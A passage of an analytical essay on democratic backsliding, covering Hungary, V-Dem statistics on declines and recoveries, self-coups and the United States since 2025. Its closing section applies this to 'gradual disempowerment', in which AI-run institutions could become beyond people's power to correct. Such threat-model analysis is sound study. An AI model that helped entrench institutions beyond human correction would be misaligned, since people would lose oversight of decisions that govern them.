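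Daniel Hegedüs of the Institute for European Policy in Berlin told The Irish Times that Magyar faces few meaningful constraints beyond public opinion, his own popularity and perhaps the EU. Success would therefore depend on his self-restraint. Tisza's approval rating averaged 69 percent in July, and Fidesz has lost support since the election. In Luo and Przeworski's model, voters are most willing to let a leader entrench himself when they like him much better than his opponents.

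Carothers also worries about a confrontational style that borders on imperious, ČT24 reports, and thinks the government sometimes skips debates it should have. He adds that Magyar has admitted mistakes and reconsidered some bad nominations, which Orbán rarely did. In May, Sulyok asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, whose opinions are not binding. The commission was due to consider the case on 11–12 December 2026, almost five months after Sulyok left office, according to Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*.

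Changes to the election law would reveal more about Magyar's intentions. Portfolio reports that Márton Melléthei-Barna, a deputy leader of Tisza's parliamentary group, personally supports abolishing the extra seats for the winner. A party that planned to entrench itself would be unlikely to give those up. But he also cites past fraud as a reason to make Hungarians abroad vote in person at designated offices instead of by post. Most postal votes have gone to Fidesz, so this change could help Tisza.

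Magyar has promised a more open process for replacing the whole constitution. *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026) describes a draft law that the government published in early December and opened to public comment until 15 January. A forty-member body would help prepare the new constitution's text. The governing party would nominate ten members, opposition groups in parliament six, and parties outside parliament four. Civic organisations that work on the rule of law would nominate seven, and the rest would come from the legal profession, universities and research institutions.

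Magyar expects the work to take about a year and says voters must approve the result in a referendum. This is far more consultation than Fidesz allowed in 2011, when its coalition passed a constitution alone. However, the new body would only assist the government, and Tisza has enough seats to adopt a text that every other party opposes. The referendum would then be the main remaining check, and the party that wrote the question may still be very popular when the vote takes place.

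## How often erosion has been stopped or reversed

Hungary, Poland and Brazil voted out the leaders who had weakened their democracies, but examples from other countries would be less encouraging. Counts of outcomes across many cases of decline are a better test of premise 2, that defenders mostly fail to act in time, and premise 4, that lost checks are hard to restore. Published success rates range from about 10 to 70 percent, largely because researchers study different sets of cases and define success differently.

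### How researchers date a decline

Most of these counts use data from V-Dem, which collects ratings from more than 4,200 country experts. Several experts answer each question about a country, such as how much officials harass journalists, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. A strict expert's 3 may mean the same as a lenient expert's 4, so a statistical model estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is and adjusts the ratings. V-Dem then combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1.

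The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: elected officials, the right to vote, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. It is the average of two numbers. The first is the product of all five components, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. The second is a weighted average in which the last three components count for a quarter each and the first two for an eighth each. Suppose that a country scores 1 on elected officials and the right to vote, and 0.9 on everything else. Its index is

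½ × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) + ½ × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 0.83.

If the government then takes over much of the press and freedom of expression drops to 0.7, the index falls to 0.72, even though elections are as clean as before.

A fall of this size is just enough to count as an episode of decline. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a decline as starting when the index drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and counts it only if the total drop reaches 0.1. The decline ends when the index rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.1 over five years, or barely moves for five years.

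These thresholds filter out noise, but they could also filter out very slow erosion. A country that lost 0.009 a year would lose 0.18 in twenty years without starting an episode. Real scores move too unevenly for this to be common, but the slower a decline is, the more likely the method is to miss it or date its start too late.

### Whether democracy is declining worldwide

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries in decline at the end of 2025 and 18 improving. Ten of the 18 were U-turns, meaning that the improvement closely followed a decline. The 44 include autocracies that were becoming harsher, so fewer than 44 were backsliding democracies.

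The number of declining countries has fallen from 50 in 2021, but the report warns against concluding that the worst is over. Eleven of the declines in the previous year's report have since ended, and ten new ones have begun. A decline can also end because the leader has got what he wanted. Russia and Turkey are no longer on the list because both are now stable autocracies.

Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined much worldwide. In 2024 Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at indicators that require little expert judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Expert ratings may show more decline because experts have become gloomier, perhaps from reading so much about backsliding, or because leaders have moved to subtler methods that only experts can detect.

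V-Dem researchers replied that such indicators leave out much of what makes a country democratic, and that there was little evidence that experts had become more pessimistic. Hungary supports the first point, since it kept holding multiparty elections while Orbán's government took over most of the media. But one country can't settle a dispute about the world average, and Bright Line Watch's surveys show that it is hard to rule out a shift in experts' standards.

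The measured decline also depends on whether the average is weighted by population. The 2026 report by Nord and colleagues gives scores on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds checks on the executive to the electoral index. The average country's score is 10 percent below its 2012 peak, while the population-weighted average is 30 percent below its 2003 peak because India and other large countries declined. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* argues that early claims of a global decline were overstated, and *Global Challenges to Democracy* notes that scholars still disagree over whether democracy has declined or only levelled off.

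Premises 2 and 4 concern what happens in countries that do decline, so they don't depend on a worldwide decline. But biased ratings could distort the evidence for these premises too. If overly pessimistic experts lowered a healthy country's score by 0.1 and later raised it again, researchers would record a decline and a recovery that never happened.

### How many democracies survive a decline

V-Dem's *U-turns* (2025) counts 64 declines that began in democracies between 1994 and 2023. Democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 cases with a known outcome (84 percent), meaning that the country became an autocracy at least for a time. Vanessa Boese and her co-authors similarly estimated in 2021 that only about one in five democracies avoids breakdown once a decline has begun.

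The 84 percent figure is probably too high because it counts a breakdown as soon as it happens but a survival only when the decline is over. Fifteen countries were still declining in 2023 and had not broken down. Even if all fifteen survived, 41 of the 64 declines, or 64 percent, would have ended in breakdown, which is still a majority and supports premise 2.

"Breakdown" sounds more final than it is, though. Hungary had broken down in this sense years before its voters removed Orbán.

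The 84 percent figure also leaves out attempts that failed before the index fell by 0.1. V-Dem reports that 54 percent of democracies had no decline that large after 1994. In some of those democracies, courts, parties or voters may have stopped an attempt early.

Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, counted attempts to erode democracy instead. She looked for elected leaders who weakened both horizontal and vertical accountability. She measured horizontal accountability with five V-Dem indicators, such as whether the government complies with the high court, and vertical accountability with seven, such as the harassment of journalists. A country became a candidate case if at least one indicator of each kind had clearly fallen within five years. She then excluded leaders who had not come to power in a democracy.

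This procedure yielded 26 attempts between 1989 and 2019. In a minority of them the leader destroyed democracy, and in most the leader was forced out of office. That is a much better record for democracy's defenders than V-Dem's 84 percent. It is also more relevant to premise 2, because V-Dem's declines include military coups and civil wars, which voters and judges have less chance of stopping.

However, some leaders lost power by undemocratic means, as when the Thai army overthrew Thaksin, so Laebens's result does not mean that democracy usually won. Her method also detects an attempt only if the indicators visibly drop, so it misses proposals that failed at once, such as Thaksin's plan for a board to monitor the media. We don't know how many attempts ended that way, so we can't say what share of all attempts succeed.

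*Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) compares five democracies that survived with similar cases to investigate why some democracies survive. According to V-Dem's summary, leaders in the surviving countries typically made critical errors, such as mismanaging the economy or becoming involved in high-level corruption. In South Korea, for example, parliament impeached President Park Geun-hye over a corruption scandal in 2016, and the Constitutional Court removed her in 2017.

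If survival often depends on such mistakes, defenders are weaker than even the low survival rate suggests, because a more careful leader might have beaten them. But Park lost the presidency over her mistake only because the court and parliament were still independent enough to act on it. President Maduro stayed in office through a far worse economic collapse in Venezuela. The five pairs are also too few to show how often luck decides the outcome. Boese and her co-authors, who studied many more cases, found that democracies were more likely to survive if they had strong courts and a longer democratic past.

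### Whether wealth protects a democracy

Rich democracies with long histories have rarely broken down. Robert Kaufman's *Democratic Resilience in the United States* cites a finding by Adam Przeworski and his co-authors that no democracy had failed in a country richer than Argentina was before its 1976 coup. It also cites Daniel Treisman's 2023 conclusion that the rate of breakdown is extremely low in rich, long-standing democracies. Treisman also noted that the share of liberal democracies had fallen from 24 to 19 percent since 2010, but the share of democracies of any kind was close to its all-time high.

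The situation was somewhat worse two years later. V-Dem classified 31 of 179 countries (17 percent) as liberal democracies at the end of 2025, and 87 (49 percent) as democracies of some kind. The United States was not classified as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years. According to the 2026 report by Nord and colleagues, only six countries have had a larger single-year drop than the United States since 2000. Five of the drops followed military coups, and the sixth followed a self-coup in Tunisia.

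The United States still counts as an electoral democracy, so its decline does not contradict Treisman's estimate, which was about breakdown. However, V-Dem rates elections only in years when a country holds national ones, so nothing that happened to the American electoral system in 2025 could have lowered that year's score, and the 2026 midterm elections are the first real test.

Treisman's low rate may also be the wrong one to use once a decline has started. Boese and her co-authors found that richer democracies are less likely to begin declining, but no more likely to survive if they do. Suppose a rich democracy has a 0.5 percent chance of starting to decline in any year, and 80 percent of declines end in breakdown. A decline that ends in breakdown would then begin once every 250 years on average, but once a decline was under way, the risk of breakdown would be 80 percent. That figure is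 surely too high for the United States, since few earlier cases had courts like America's or two centuries of elections behind them, but the country's long record without a breakdown is still weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Hungary is a partial counterexample to the idea that wealth protects democracy, because the World Bank classes it as high-income. But it had been democratic only since 1990, so it lacked the long democratic history that Treisman's estimate requires.

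### How many countries recover

Nord and colleagues count a U-turn when an improvement of at least 0.1 begins within five years of the end of a decline. They found 98 U-turns, called "democratic turnarounds" in their working paper, in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022. From 1900 to the mid-1990s, 66 of 158 completed declines (42 percent) were followed by a U-turn. Since then, 32 of 46 (70 percent) have been. In 91 of the 98 cases, the country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy or exceeded it.

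These numbers are the best evidence against premise 4, but the 70 percent leaves out 40 declines that were still going on at the end of 2022. Declines that reverse quickly are completed quickly, so they are overrepresented among the 46. The share would be 37 percent (32 of 86) if none of the 40 turned around, and 84 percent if all of them did. Nord and colleagues point out that about 28 of the 40 would turn around if they followed the recent trend. That assumes long-running declines are as easy to reverse as short ones.

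A U-turn also does not always lead to democracy. More than half of the 98 U-turns began in autocracies, and 48 ended in them. A dictatorship that cracks down and then relaxes can count, although no democracy has recovered. The method excludes recoveries that begin too long after the decline ends. Argentina's junta took power in 1976, but improvement began six years after the decline had ended, so the country's return to democracy in 1983, one of the best known of the century, is not counted.

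Recoveries may not last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) looked only at turnarounds that ended in democracy and asked whether the countries kept their new level of democracy for five years. Before 1994, about 82 percent did. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have, and both stopped being democratic in the sixth year.

The paper's numbers are slightly inconsistent. The two successes are 10.5 percent of 19 cases, but the text lists 21 recoveries since 1994, five of them too recent to judge. Excluding those five, the rate would be two out of 16, or 12.5 percent. Either way, close to nine in ten recoveries failed the test.

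The test is strict. A country fails if its index drops by more than 0.05 in five years, half the drop V-Dem requires for an episode of decline. A new democracy that slipped from 0.70 to 0.64 would fail even though it might still be far freer than under the old leader, and some drops of that size could be noise. The result shows that countries rarely keep everything they regain, but it does not show that nine in ten return to authoritarian rule.

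Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recoveries fade: the old leader's laws and appointees remain, the new leaders find his powers useful, and foreign governments now do less to support democracy. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers. Officials loyal to his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa, obstructed reform, and Sirisena's coalition split. In 2018 he dismissed his own prime minister and gave the job to Rajapaksa. That move failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency the following year.

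In 2021, Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema defeated the president who had jailed him. He decriminalised criticism of the president, but his government later stopped opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. Although Hichilema had suffered from the lack of checks on power, his government still weakened them once they stood in its way, which shows why voters can't rely on a new leader's past to guarantee restraint.

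### Putting the figures side by side

In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Scheppele uses both studies to judge Hungary's chances. She writes that nearly 70 percent of 102 attempted U-turns from 1900 to 2023 ended in democracy, and that 33 of the 39 democracies that broke down became democratic again. But she adds that 90 percent of the democracies that recovered in the last thirty years had another autocratic episode within five years.

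The figure of 33 out of 39 agrees with the working paper by Nord and colleagues, who also count 39 democracies that broke down and report that almost all of them became democracies again. The first figure is harder to match. In the working paper, 50 of 98 turnarounds (51 percent) ended in democracy. Four more cases could raise that to 53 percent at most, unless the researchers also reclassified many old ones. Scheppele may have confused this share with the share of recent declines that turned around, which the working paper gives as "almost 70 percent." Her 90 percent comes from Bianchi and colleagues, but "another autocratic episode" is too strong a description of a drop of 0.05.

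With those corrections, the high and low figures no longer conflict, because they answer different questions.

| Source | Cases at the start | Period | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues | Completed declines in any country | Mid-1990s to 2022 | An improvement of at least 0.1 begins within five years | 32 of 46 |
| V-Dem | Declines that began in democracies | 1994 to 2023 | Democracy never breaks down | 8 of 49 |
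| Bianchi and colleagues | Recoveries that ended in democracy | 1994 to 2022 | The index falls by no more than 0.05 in five years | About 1 in 10 |
| Somer and McCoy | Countries with backsliding | Since 1990 | The country regains its original quality of democracy | 4 of 25 |

Of V-Dem's 49 declines with a known outcome, 8 democracies survived and 41 broke down. V-Dem reports that 54 percent of breakdowns since 1994 led to a U-turn, which would be about 22 of the 41. By this rough estimate, around 30 of the 49 countries, or 61 percent, either kept democracy or got it back. Even with all eight survivors still stable, that number would fall to about 10, or 20 percent, if only one in ten of the 22 recoveries lasted.

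That is close to the 16 percent Somer and McCoy find with a separate list of countries. Three of their four recoveries are also less than five years old, so they may not last.

The calculation mixes datasets with different rules, and its lower figure is pessimistic because the one in ten comes from a strict test. Still, it suggests that premise 4 depends on what "lost checks" means. The premise is false if the phrase means the chance to vote a government out, because countries often regain competitive elections within a few years. It is much better supported if the checks include independent courts and a free press that last under the next government.

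### Whether slow declines are harder to reverse

Bermeo thought that today's forms of backsliding would be easier to reverse than past coups. One reason to agree is that aggrandizement leaves in place parties and elections that opponents can use. The rise in U-turns from 42 to 70 percent of completed declines also fits her view, although some of those U-turns were recoveries from recent coups.

Nord and colleagues expect the opposite. After a short coup, a country can reopen its parliament and courts with the same people and much the same routines. If a leader has spent years bringing those institutions under his control, less of them is left to restore. In the average turnaround, the decline lasted 2.9 years, followed by 2.4 years of stagnation and 3.7 years of recovery. Most of the successes therefore came after declines much shorter than Hungary's.

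Seven turnarounds left the country substantially less democratic than before the decline. In these cases the decline lasted 5.6 years on average and took the index from 0.56 to 0.14, and the recovery raised it only to 0.30. This is consistent with slow declines doing more lasting damage, but these declines were also unusually deep, and seven cases are too few to separate the effect of depth from that of duration.

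Both views may be right about different stages. Voters can remove an elected leader more easily than they can remove a junta, but his successor may need longer to repair the damage. Hungary and Poland both fit this pattern.

V-Dem advises opponents to act within one electoral cycle, because countries that stopped a decline did so after about four years on average. That average may partly reflect which declines were easy to stop, since a weak leader will lose early whatever his opponents do. V-Dem also finds that no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after more than ten years of decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia, and it calls reversal after that point close to impossible.

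Hungary's decline lasted well over ten years, and V-Dem still listed it as ongoing at the end of 2025. If Hungary's scores return to their earlier level, it will be the first clear exception.

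## Whether gradualness itself weakens resistance

Democracies that decline for more than ten years almost never recover fully. This does not show that slowness weakened resistance, since a decline may last that long because nobody could stop it. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that gradualness helps cause resistance to fail. If it is true, a leader who did the same things quickly would have met more resistance, or met it sooner.

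The rival explanation is that a leader with loyal voters and a large majority in parliament can overcome resistance at any speed. Haggard and Kaufman treat incremental abuses as a separate mechanism, but they studied only countries that backslid, so it is hard to tell how much gradualness contributes beyond polarization and control of the legislature. Leaders known for gradual methods also moved fast when they could. Orbán's government passed twelve constitutional amendments in about a year, and Bukele's allies replaced El Salvador's top judges in one night.

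The Monkey Cage's *Hungarians vote today but are voters enough to protect democracy* (2018) describes a survey that gave Hungarians information about their government's reforms before an election. Fidesz voters approved of the reforms and did not react to the information, however it was presented. Other Hungarians were more critical, especially when the information came in a partisan context, but dry technical facts had no consistent effect on either group. Orbán therefore had little need to go slowly to keep his own supporters' approval, though dull, technical measures may have helped him avoid criticism from other Hungarians.

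### When ten small breaches cost less than one

Speed could matter if voters react disproportionately to large breaches. Suppose that the penalty for a breach is the square of its size. A leader who commits one breach of size 1 pays a penalty of 1. If he divides it into ten breaches of size 0.1, each costs him 0.01, and together they cost

10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

He has done the same harm for a tenth of the penalty. If the penalty were proportional to the size of the breach, his penalty would be no smaller.

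The reduction in the penalty also depends on voters judging each step alone. If they judge all the steps so far together, the penalty reaches 0.25 after five steps and 1 after ten, the same as for a single large breach. The tenth step then adds 0.19, nineteen times as much as the first.

Most voters probably remember some of what came before. If they carry over 90 percent of the remembered total from one step to the next, it reaches 0.65 after ten steps, and the penalty is 0.42. If they carry over only half, the total never exceeds 0.2 and the penalty never exceeds 0.04, however long the leader continues. If voters forget more when steps are further apart, the leader gains by spacing them out, and opponents can reduce that gain by reminding voters of earlier steps.

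In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) used an experiment to study how voters respond to a series of breaches. In January 2024, 4,234 Americans read about a fictional state governor who shared their policy preferences and, unless they were independents, their party. In the story, he took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to remove him in a recall election.

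For three of the four groups, all six actions were undemocratic. People in an earlier survey had rated how harmful each one was. They rated barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities the least harmful, and proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission the most harmful. One group saw the mildest action first, another saw the worst first, and a third saw them in a mixed order. The fourth group read about a governor who was controversial but broke no democratic rules.

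When the mildest breach came first, 30 percent of respondents voted to recall the governor immediately, compared with 52 percent when the worst came first. Respondents to the earlier survey had rated the harm of these two breaches at 50 and 68 on a scale from 0 to 100. The worst breach was rated about 1.4 times as harmful but led 1.7 times as many people to vote for recall. This is roughly what we would expect if the penalty grew with the square of the harm, although two points on a survey scale are not enough to establish a formula.

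But many respondents do not seem to have judged each breach separately. In the worst-first group, a third of those who had kept the governor after the first breach voted to recall him after the second, even though it was milder. If they had judged the second breach alone, they should have tolerated it too. By the end, only 18 to 19 percent of each group had never voted for recall, whatever the order of the breaches.

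Some of those later votes may have other causes. Respondents did not all agree on which breaches were worse, and 60 percent of those who read about the merely controversial governor also voted to recall him at some point. The experiment also made the earlier actions easy to remember, because people read about all six in one sitting with no other news in between, while real voters would have seen them spread over fifteen months.

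The order still affected how soon people acted. After two breaches, 68 percent of the worst-first group had voted for recall at least once, compared with 46 percent of the mildest-first group. A majority of the mildest-first group therefore did not turn against the governor until at least the third breach, six months or more later in the story than in the worst-first group. The mixed order protected him about as well as the mildest-first order, so a leader may not need a careful plan as long as he doesn't start with something shocking. These results also count against the tactic described in Grillo and Prato's *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, in which a leader alarms voters early and gains when he does less than they feared.

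Yeung varied only the order of the breaches. A direct test of premise 3 would compare one large breach with several small ones that do the same total harm.

### Leaders who moved suddenly

Sudden breaches by elected leaders have ended very differently.

| Self-coup | Leader's standing with the public | Army | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, April 1992 | Popular | Supported him | He closed Congress and stayed in office until 2000 |
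| Guatemala, May 1993 | Unpopular | Supported him at first, then withdrew | He left office within about a week |
| Tunisia, July 2021 | Popular | Supported him | He suspended parliament and later replaced the constitution |
| Peru, December 2022 | Unpopular | Refused to support him | Congress removed him and police arrested him the same day |
| South Korea, December 2024 | Unpopular | Divided | He lifted martial law within hours and lost office in April 2025 |

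All five leaders moved fast, so speed cannot explain why two succeeded and three failed. Public and military support fits the outcomes much better. Many Peruvians in 1992 and Tunisians in 2021 despised their parliament and welcomed their president's move. President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala copied Alberto Fujimori's methods a year after they worked in Peru, but the Constitutional Court, business leaders and protesters opposed him, and the army abandoned him.

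South Korea seems to be the best example of a sudden breach provoking resistance. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. According to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, he personally told troops to stop the National Assembly from voting to lift it and planned to have the leaders of both main parties arrested. The speaker climbed a wall to get into the building. All 190 members who reached the chamber voted against martial law, and Yoon announced at about 4:30 a.m. that he would lift it.

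Nobody needed to debate whether soldiers at parliament threatened democracy, so people could coordinate within minutes. GIGA, a German research institute, attributes Yoon's failure to the swift and united response of opposition parties and civil society, but adds that a less amateurish attempt might have worked. If troops had sealed the building an hour earlier, surprise would have left Yoon's opponents no time to organise.

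Yoon was also weak before he declared martial law. His approval rating was around 20 percent, and his opponents had enough votes to lift martial law without his party's help. Only 18 of the 190 votes to lift it came from his party, and the other 172 were a majority of the 300-member assembly. 38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) points out that scholars usually expect the army to decide whether a self-coup succeeds, but in South Korea the legislature played a large part in the outcome.

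None of the five leaders controlled the legislature when he acted. A president whose party has two-thirds of the seats can change the constitution lawfully and seldom needs a self-coup. Comparing self-coups with gradual erosion therefore also means comparing leaders who lacked votes in the legislature with leaders who had them.

### Why success rates are misleading

John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who have compiled a dataset of coups since the Second World War, count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders (Asia Times, December 2024). They report that more than four out of five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, but his list is not limited to leaders of democracies. He also finds that existing datasets differ considerably in which events they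 include.

Self-coups have succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, while leaders destroyed democracy in only a minority of the 26 attempts at slower erosion that Laebens studied. This seems to count against premise 3, because it suggests that fast methods work better than slow ones. But the two measures of success differ, since a self-coup can succeed in closing a parliament without ending democracy for good.

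Leaders also choose their pace according to what they expect to work. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that coups are rare but often succeed because plotters act mainly when their chances are good. Chin and Wright likewise assume that presidents who attempt self-coups usually expect to succeed, and they consider it very unusual that Yoon acted without securing his party leaders' support.

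This kind of selection can hide a real advantage of going slowly. Suppose 50 leaders face weak opponents and 50 face strong ones. Against weak opponents, fast and slow methods both succeed 90 percent of the time. Against strong opponents, fast methods succeed 20 percent of the time and slow ones 50 percent. Leaders with weak opponents have no reason to wait, so they go fast, while the others go slowly. A researcher would then find that fast methods succeeded 90 percent of the time and slow ones only 50 percent, even though going slowly more than doubled a leader's chances against strong opponents.

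A second selection problem makes slow methods look more successful than they are. Yoon's attempt failed within hours but still entered the dataset, because everyone noticed soldiers at parliament. Counts of slow erosion miss most proposals that governments drop after early criticism. Suppose researchers record 26 slow attempts, of which ten succeed, and miss another 24 that opponents stopped early. The recorded success rate would be 38 percent, but the true rate would be 20 percent. *Dodging the autocratic bullet* tries to fill part of this gap by studying near misses, but only fairly serious episodes get called near misses.

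The 2020 conference paper *Why Stealth Authoritarianism is Harder Than It Looks* argues that slow methods have a built-in weakness, because they leave politicians with a stake in elections in place for years, with time to recover from early defeats. Opposition politicians in a country that was a democracy know how to win elections and want to keep them competitive. Some members of the ruling party also need elections, because their careers depend on mobilising voters and one-man rule would make them dispensable. A leader who expects to return to opposition one day has a further reason for restraint.

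The paper predicted that Orbán and Sheikh Hasina, then prime minister of Bangladesh, were unlikely to consolidate authoritarian regimes. Orbán lost the 2026 election. Hasina fled the country in August 2024, but only after fifteen years in power and an uprising in which security forces killed hundreds of protesters. The paper was right that neither leader could stay indefinitely, but it considered only whether elections still decided who governed. Leaders can do a great deal of damage to courts and the press while elections still do.

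### One open breach after years of erosion

Istanbul allows a comparison that avoids some of these problems, because the leader, the candidates and the voters stayed the same. In March 2019, after years of gradual erosion in Turkey, the opposition candidate Ekrem İmamoğlu won the city's mayoral election by about 13,000 votes out of more than eight million. Erdoğan's party objected, and the election board annulled the result. In the rerun, held twelve weeks after the first vote, İmamoğlu won by about 800,000.

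Svolik (2023), in *Voting Against Autocracy*, used the rerun to study three ways voters react to such a breach: some switch sides, some previous non-voters turn out, and some of the governing party's supporters stop voting. The swing suggests that an open breach can move voters whom years of smaller breaches had not. However, the annulment also took away a victory İmamoğlu's supporters had just won. They may have reacted more to that loss, and to how easy the breach was to understand, than to its suddenness.

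In March 2025 the authorities jailed İmamoğlu, by then Erdoğan's main rival for the presidency. This open breach again set off huge protests, but there was no rerun election in which people could defeat the government, and he was still in prison at the end of the year. Slow erosion may therefore help a leader get away with a sudden breach later, by first weakening the courts and other bodies that could reverse it.

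### The United States since January 2025

Donald Trump's second term is a test of rapid change by an elected government. He issued more than 140 executive orders in his first hundred days. Chin and Wright count his attempt to overturn the 2020 election result as a self-coup attempt. Many voters still chose him in 2024, so even an open breach had not permanently ended their support.

The administration says its actions make government more democratic. In a February 2025 executive order, it argued that officials who wield executive power must answer to the president because he is the one the people elected. This is a serious position in American constitutional law, and the Supreme Court largely accepted it in 2026 when it ended protections for the leaders of independent agencies. The argument does much less to justify prosecuting the president's critics, which the administration presents as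 holding people accountable for their own abuses of the justice system.

The early drop in Bright Line Watch's ratings showed that experts noticed the change almost at once. Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) reports that experts in the group's September 2025 survey rated the United States closer to Israel and Mexico than to Britain and Canada. They expected a further decline by 2027, but their ratings had partly recovered by July 2026. Other organisations remained more worried. WYSO's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026) reports that International IDEA recorded declines in nearly half of its 30 US indicators. In its *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), Freedom House rated one area of American democracy stable between July and October, five under pressure and two of serious concern.

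Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing* objects that the academics who supply such ratings are biased. Many of them probably dislike Trump. But a constant bias would lower every score by about the same amount, so it cannot easily explain why the ratings fell sharply and then partly recovered. Bias could have exaggerated the fall if Trump's return made the experts more hostile.

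Moving fast hurt the first Trump administration in court. Brookings' *Democratic erosion* (2023) reports that it lost nearly 80 percent of its administrative-law cases, largely because it disregarded basic procedures. A slower government that followed those procedures would presumably have won more often, so gradualness can weaken resistance even when it deceives no one.

The courts' record in Trump's second term is more mixed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court limited the power of lower courts to block a policy nationwide, which made fast action easier. That December it refused to let him deploy the National Guard in Illinois while a lawsuit continued, and in February 2026 it struck down tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law. These decisions depended heavily on what each law allowed, so they are weak evidence of how judges respond to speed.

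Congress, which Republicans controlled, resisted much less, though the changes were hard to miss. Pew Research Center reports that checks and balances were among the measures that fell most in V-Dem's data for 2025. This fits the rival explanation, because a party that supports its president may be as willing to let him act quickly as slowly.

Voters had their first national chance to respond on 3 November 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026). About seven in ten voters said that Congress was not doing enough to check the president. Trump called the result a "giant step back in history", according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026), but said he would accept it, according to International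 Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026).

An electoral defeat within two years, compared with Orbán's three re-elections, gives premise 3 only limited support because the defeat may have had causes other than the programme's speed. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War. The Associated Press poll also found that most voters blamed the administration for high costs, and The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) lists the war with Iran among their concerns. Trump also had a narrow House majority and could not amend the constitution, while Orbán could rewrite the election law before facing voters again. The same rapid programme might have survived under a leader with Orbán's majority, and a slower one might still have led to defeat in the United States.

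The new Congress can investigate the administration and reject the president's nominees from January 2027. But it will need two-thirds of both chambers to override his vetoes, and it cannot simply reverse the Supreme Court's ruling on independent agencies. Rapid change may have led voters to respond quickly, but by then it had already altered institutions that one election cannot restore.

### How much gradualness explains

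Premise 3 is probably true for some leaders and false for others. Bukele, Fujimori and Tunisia's Kais Saied had so much public support that they could act suddenly and still succeed, and it is hard to see what more they would have gained by going slowly. Gradualness matters more when the leader's support is limited and his opponents still have the means to remove him. Yoon and Serrano might have lasted longer if they had first weakened their opponents in less obvious steps, although neither had the votes in parliament that made this possible in Hungary.

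The experimental evidence better supports the claim that gradualness delays resistance than the claim that it leads people to accept breaches permanently. In Yeung's study, a governor who began with mild breaches kept more support for several rounds, but ended with about as many people against him as one who began with the worst breaches. The power to recall him stayed the same throughout the study, whereas a real leader can use the extra months to take over an election commission or replace judges. By the time a majority turns against him, it may no longer be able to vote him out.

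## How institutions are handing decisions to AI systems

Premise 5 is that AI-run institutions share the features that make democratic backsliding possible and hard to correct. No institution run by AI systems and beyond people's power to correct exists yet, but researchers can study movement toward one by looking at how much governments still need their citizens and how much decision-making public offices and companies have already handed to AI systems.

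### Why governments have needed their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that dependence on citizens may do more than elections to make governments serve people. Citizens pay taxes, staff government offices, fight wars and mostly obey the law voluntarily. Like von Knebel, Kulveit and colleagues think rulers shared power partly because they needed soldiers and educated workers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

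AI systems could make governments less dependent on their citizens. If AI systems do most of the economy's work, most tax revenue will come from the profits they generate. Automated surveillance and weapons would not refuse orders, and could help a government stop protests before they grow. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws so complex that people could not challenge them without AI help.

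A government's sources of revenue can affect whether it gains from repression. In a made-up example, a government collects 80 units of tax from wages and 20 from elsewhere. Closing independent newspapers and unions would bring it the equivalent of 5 units, but people would work less or emigrate, cutting wage taxes by 10 percent, or 8 units. The government therefore leaves the newspapers and unions alone. If AI companies came to pay the 80 units and wages only 20, the same crackdown would lose it just 2 units, so it would gain overall from the closures even if its ministers were no more ruthless than before.

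Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent. These states live on income such as oil revenue, tax their citizens little and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The precedent is suggestive but disputed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over many decades and did not find that oil generally made them more authoritarian. Losing the need for taxpayers may therefore be dangerous mainly where other checks are already weak. But oil states still need human officials and soldiers, so they cannot show what would happen to a government that needed neither.

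Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still formally make decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services. These benefits would make each step towards it easy to defend.

### From advice to exceptions

Suppose a housing-benefit office receives 1,000 applications a week and buys an AI system that recommends the wrong decision in 40 of them. Caseworkers who read the files carefully notice three-quarters of these errors.

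At first the system only gives advice. Caseworkers read every file, catch 30 of the 40 mistakes and sign each decision, so an applicant can ask a particular person for reasons. But the office has already lost some independent judgment, because its staff now see the recommendation before forming their own view.

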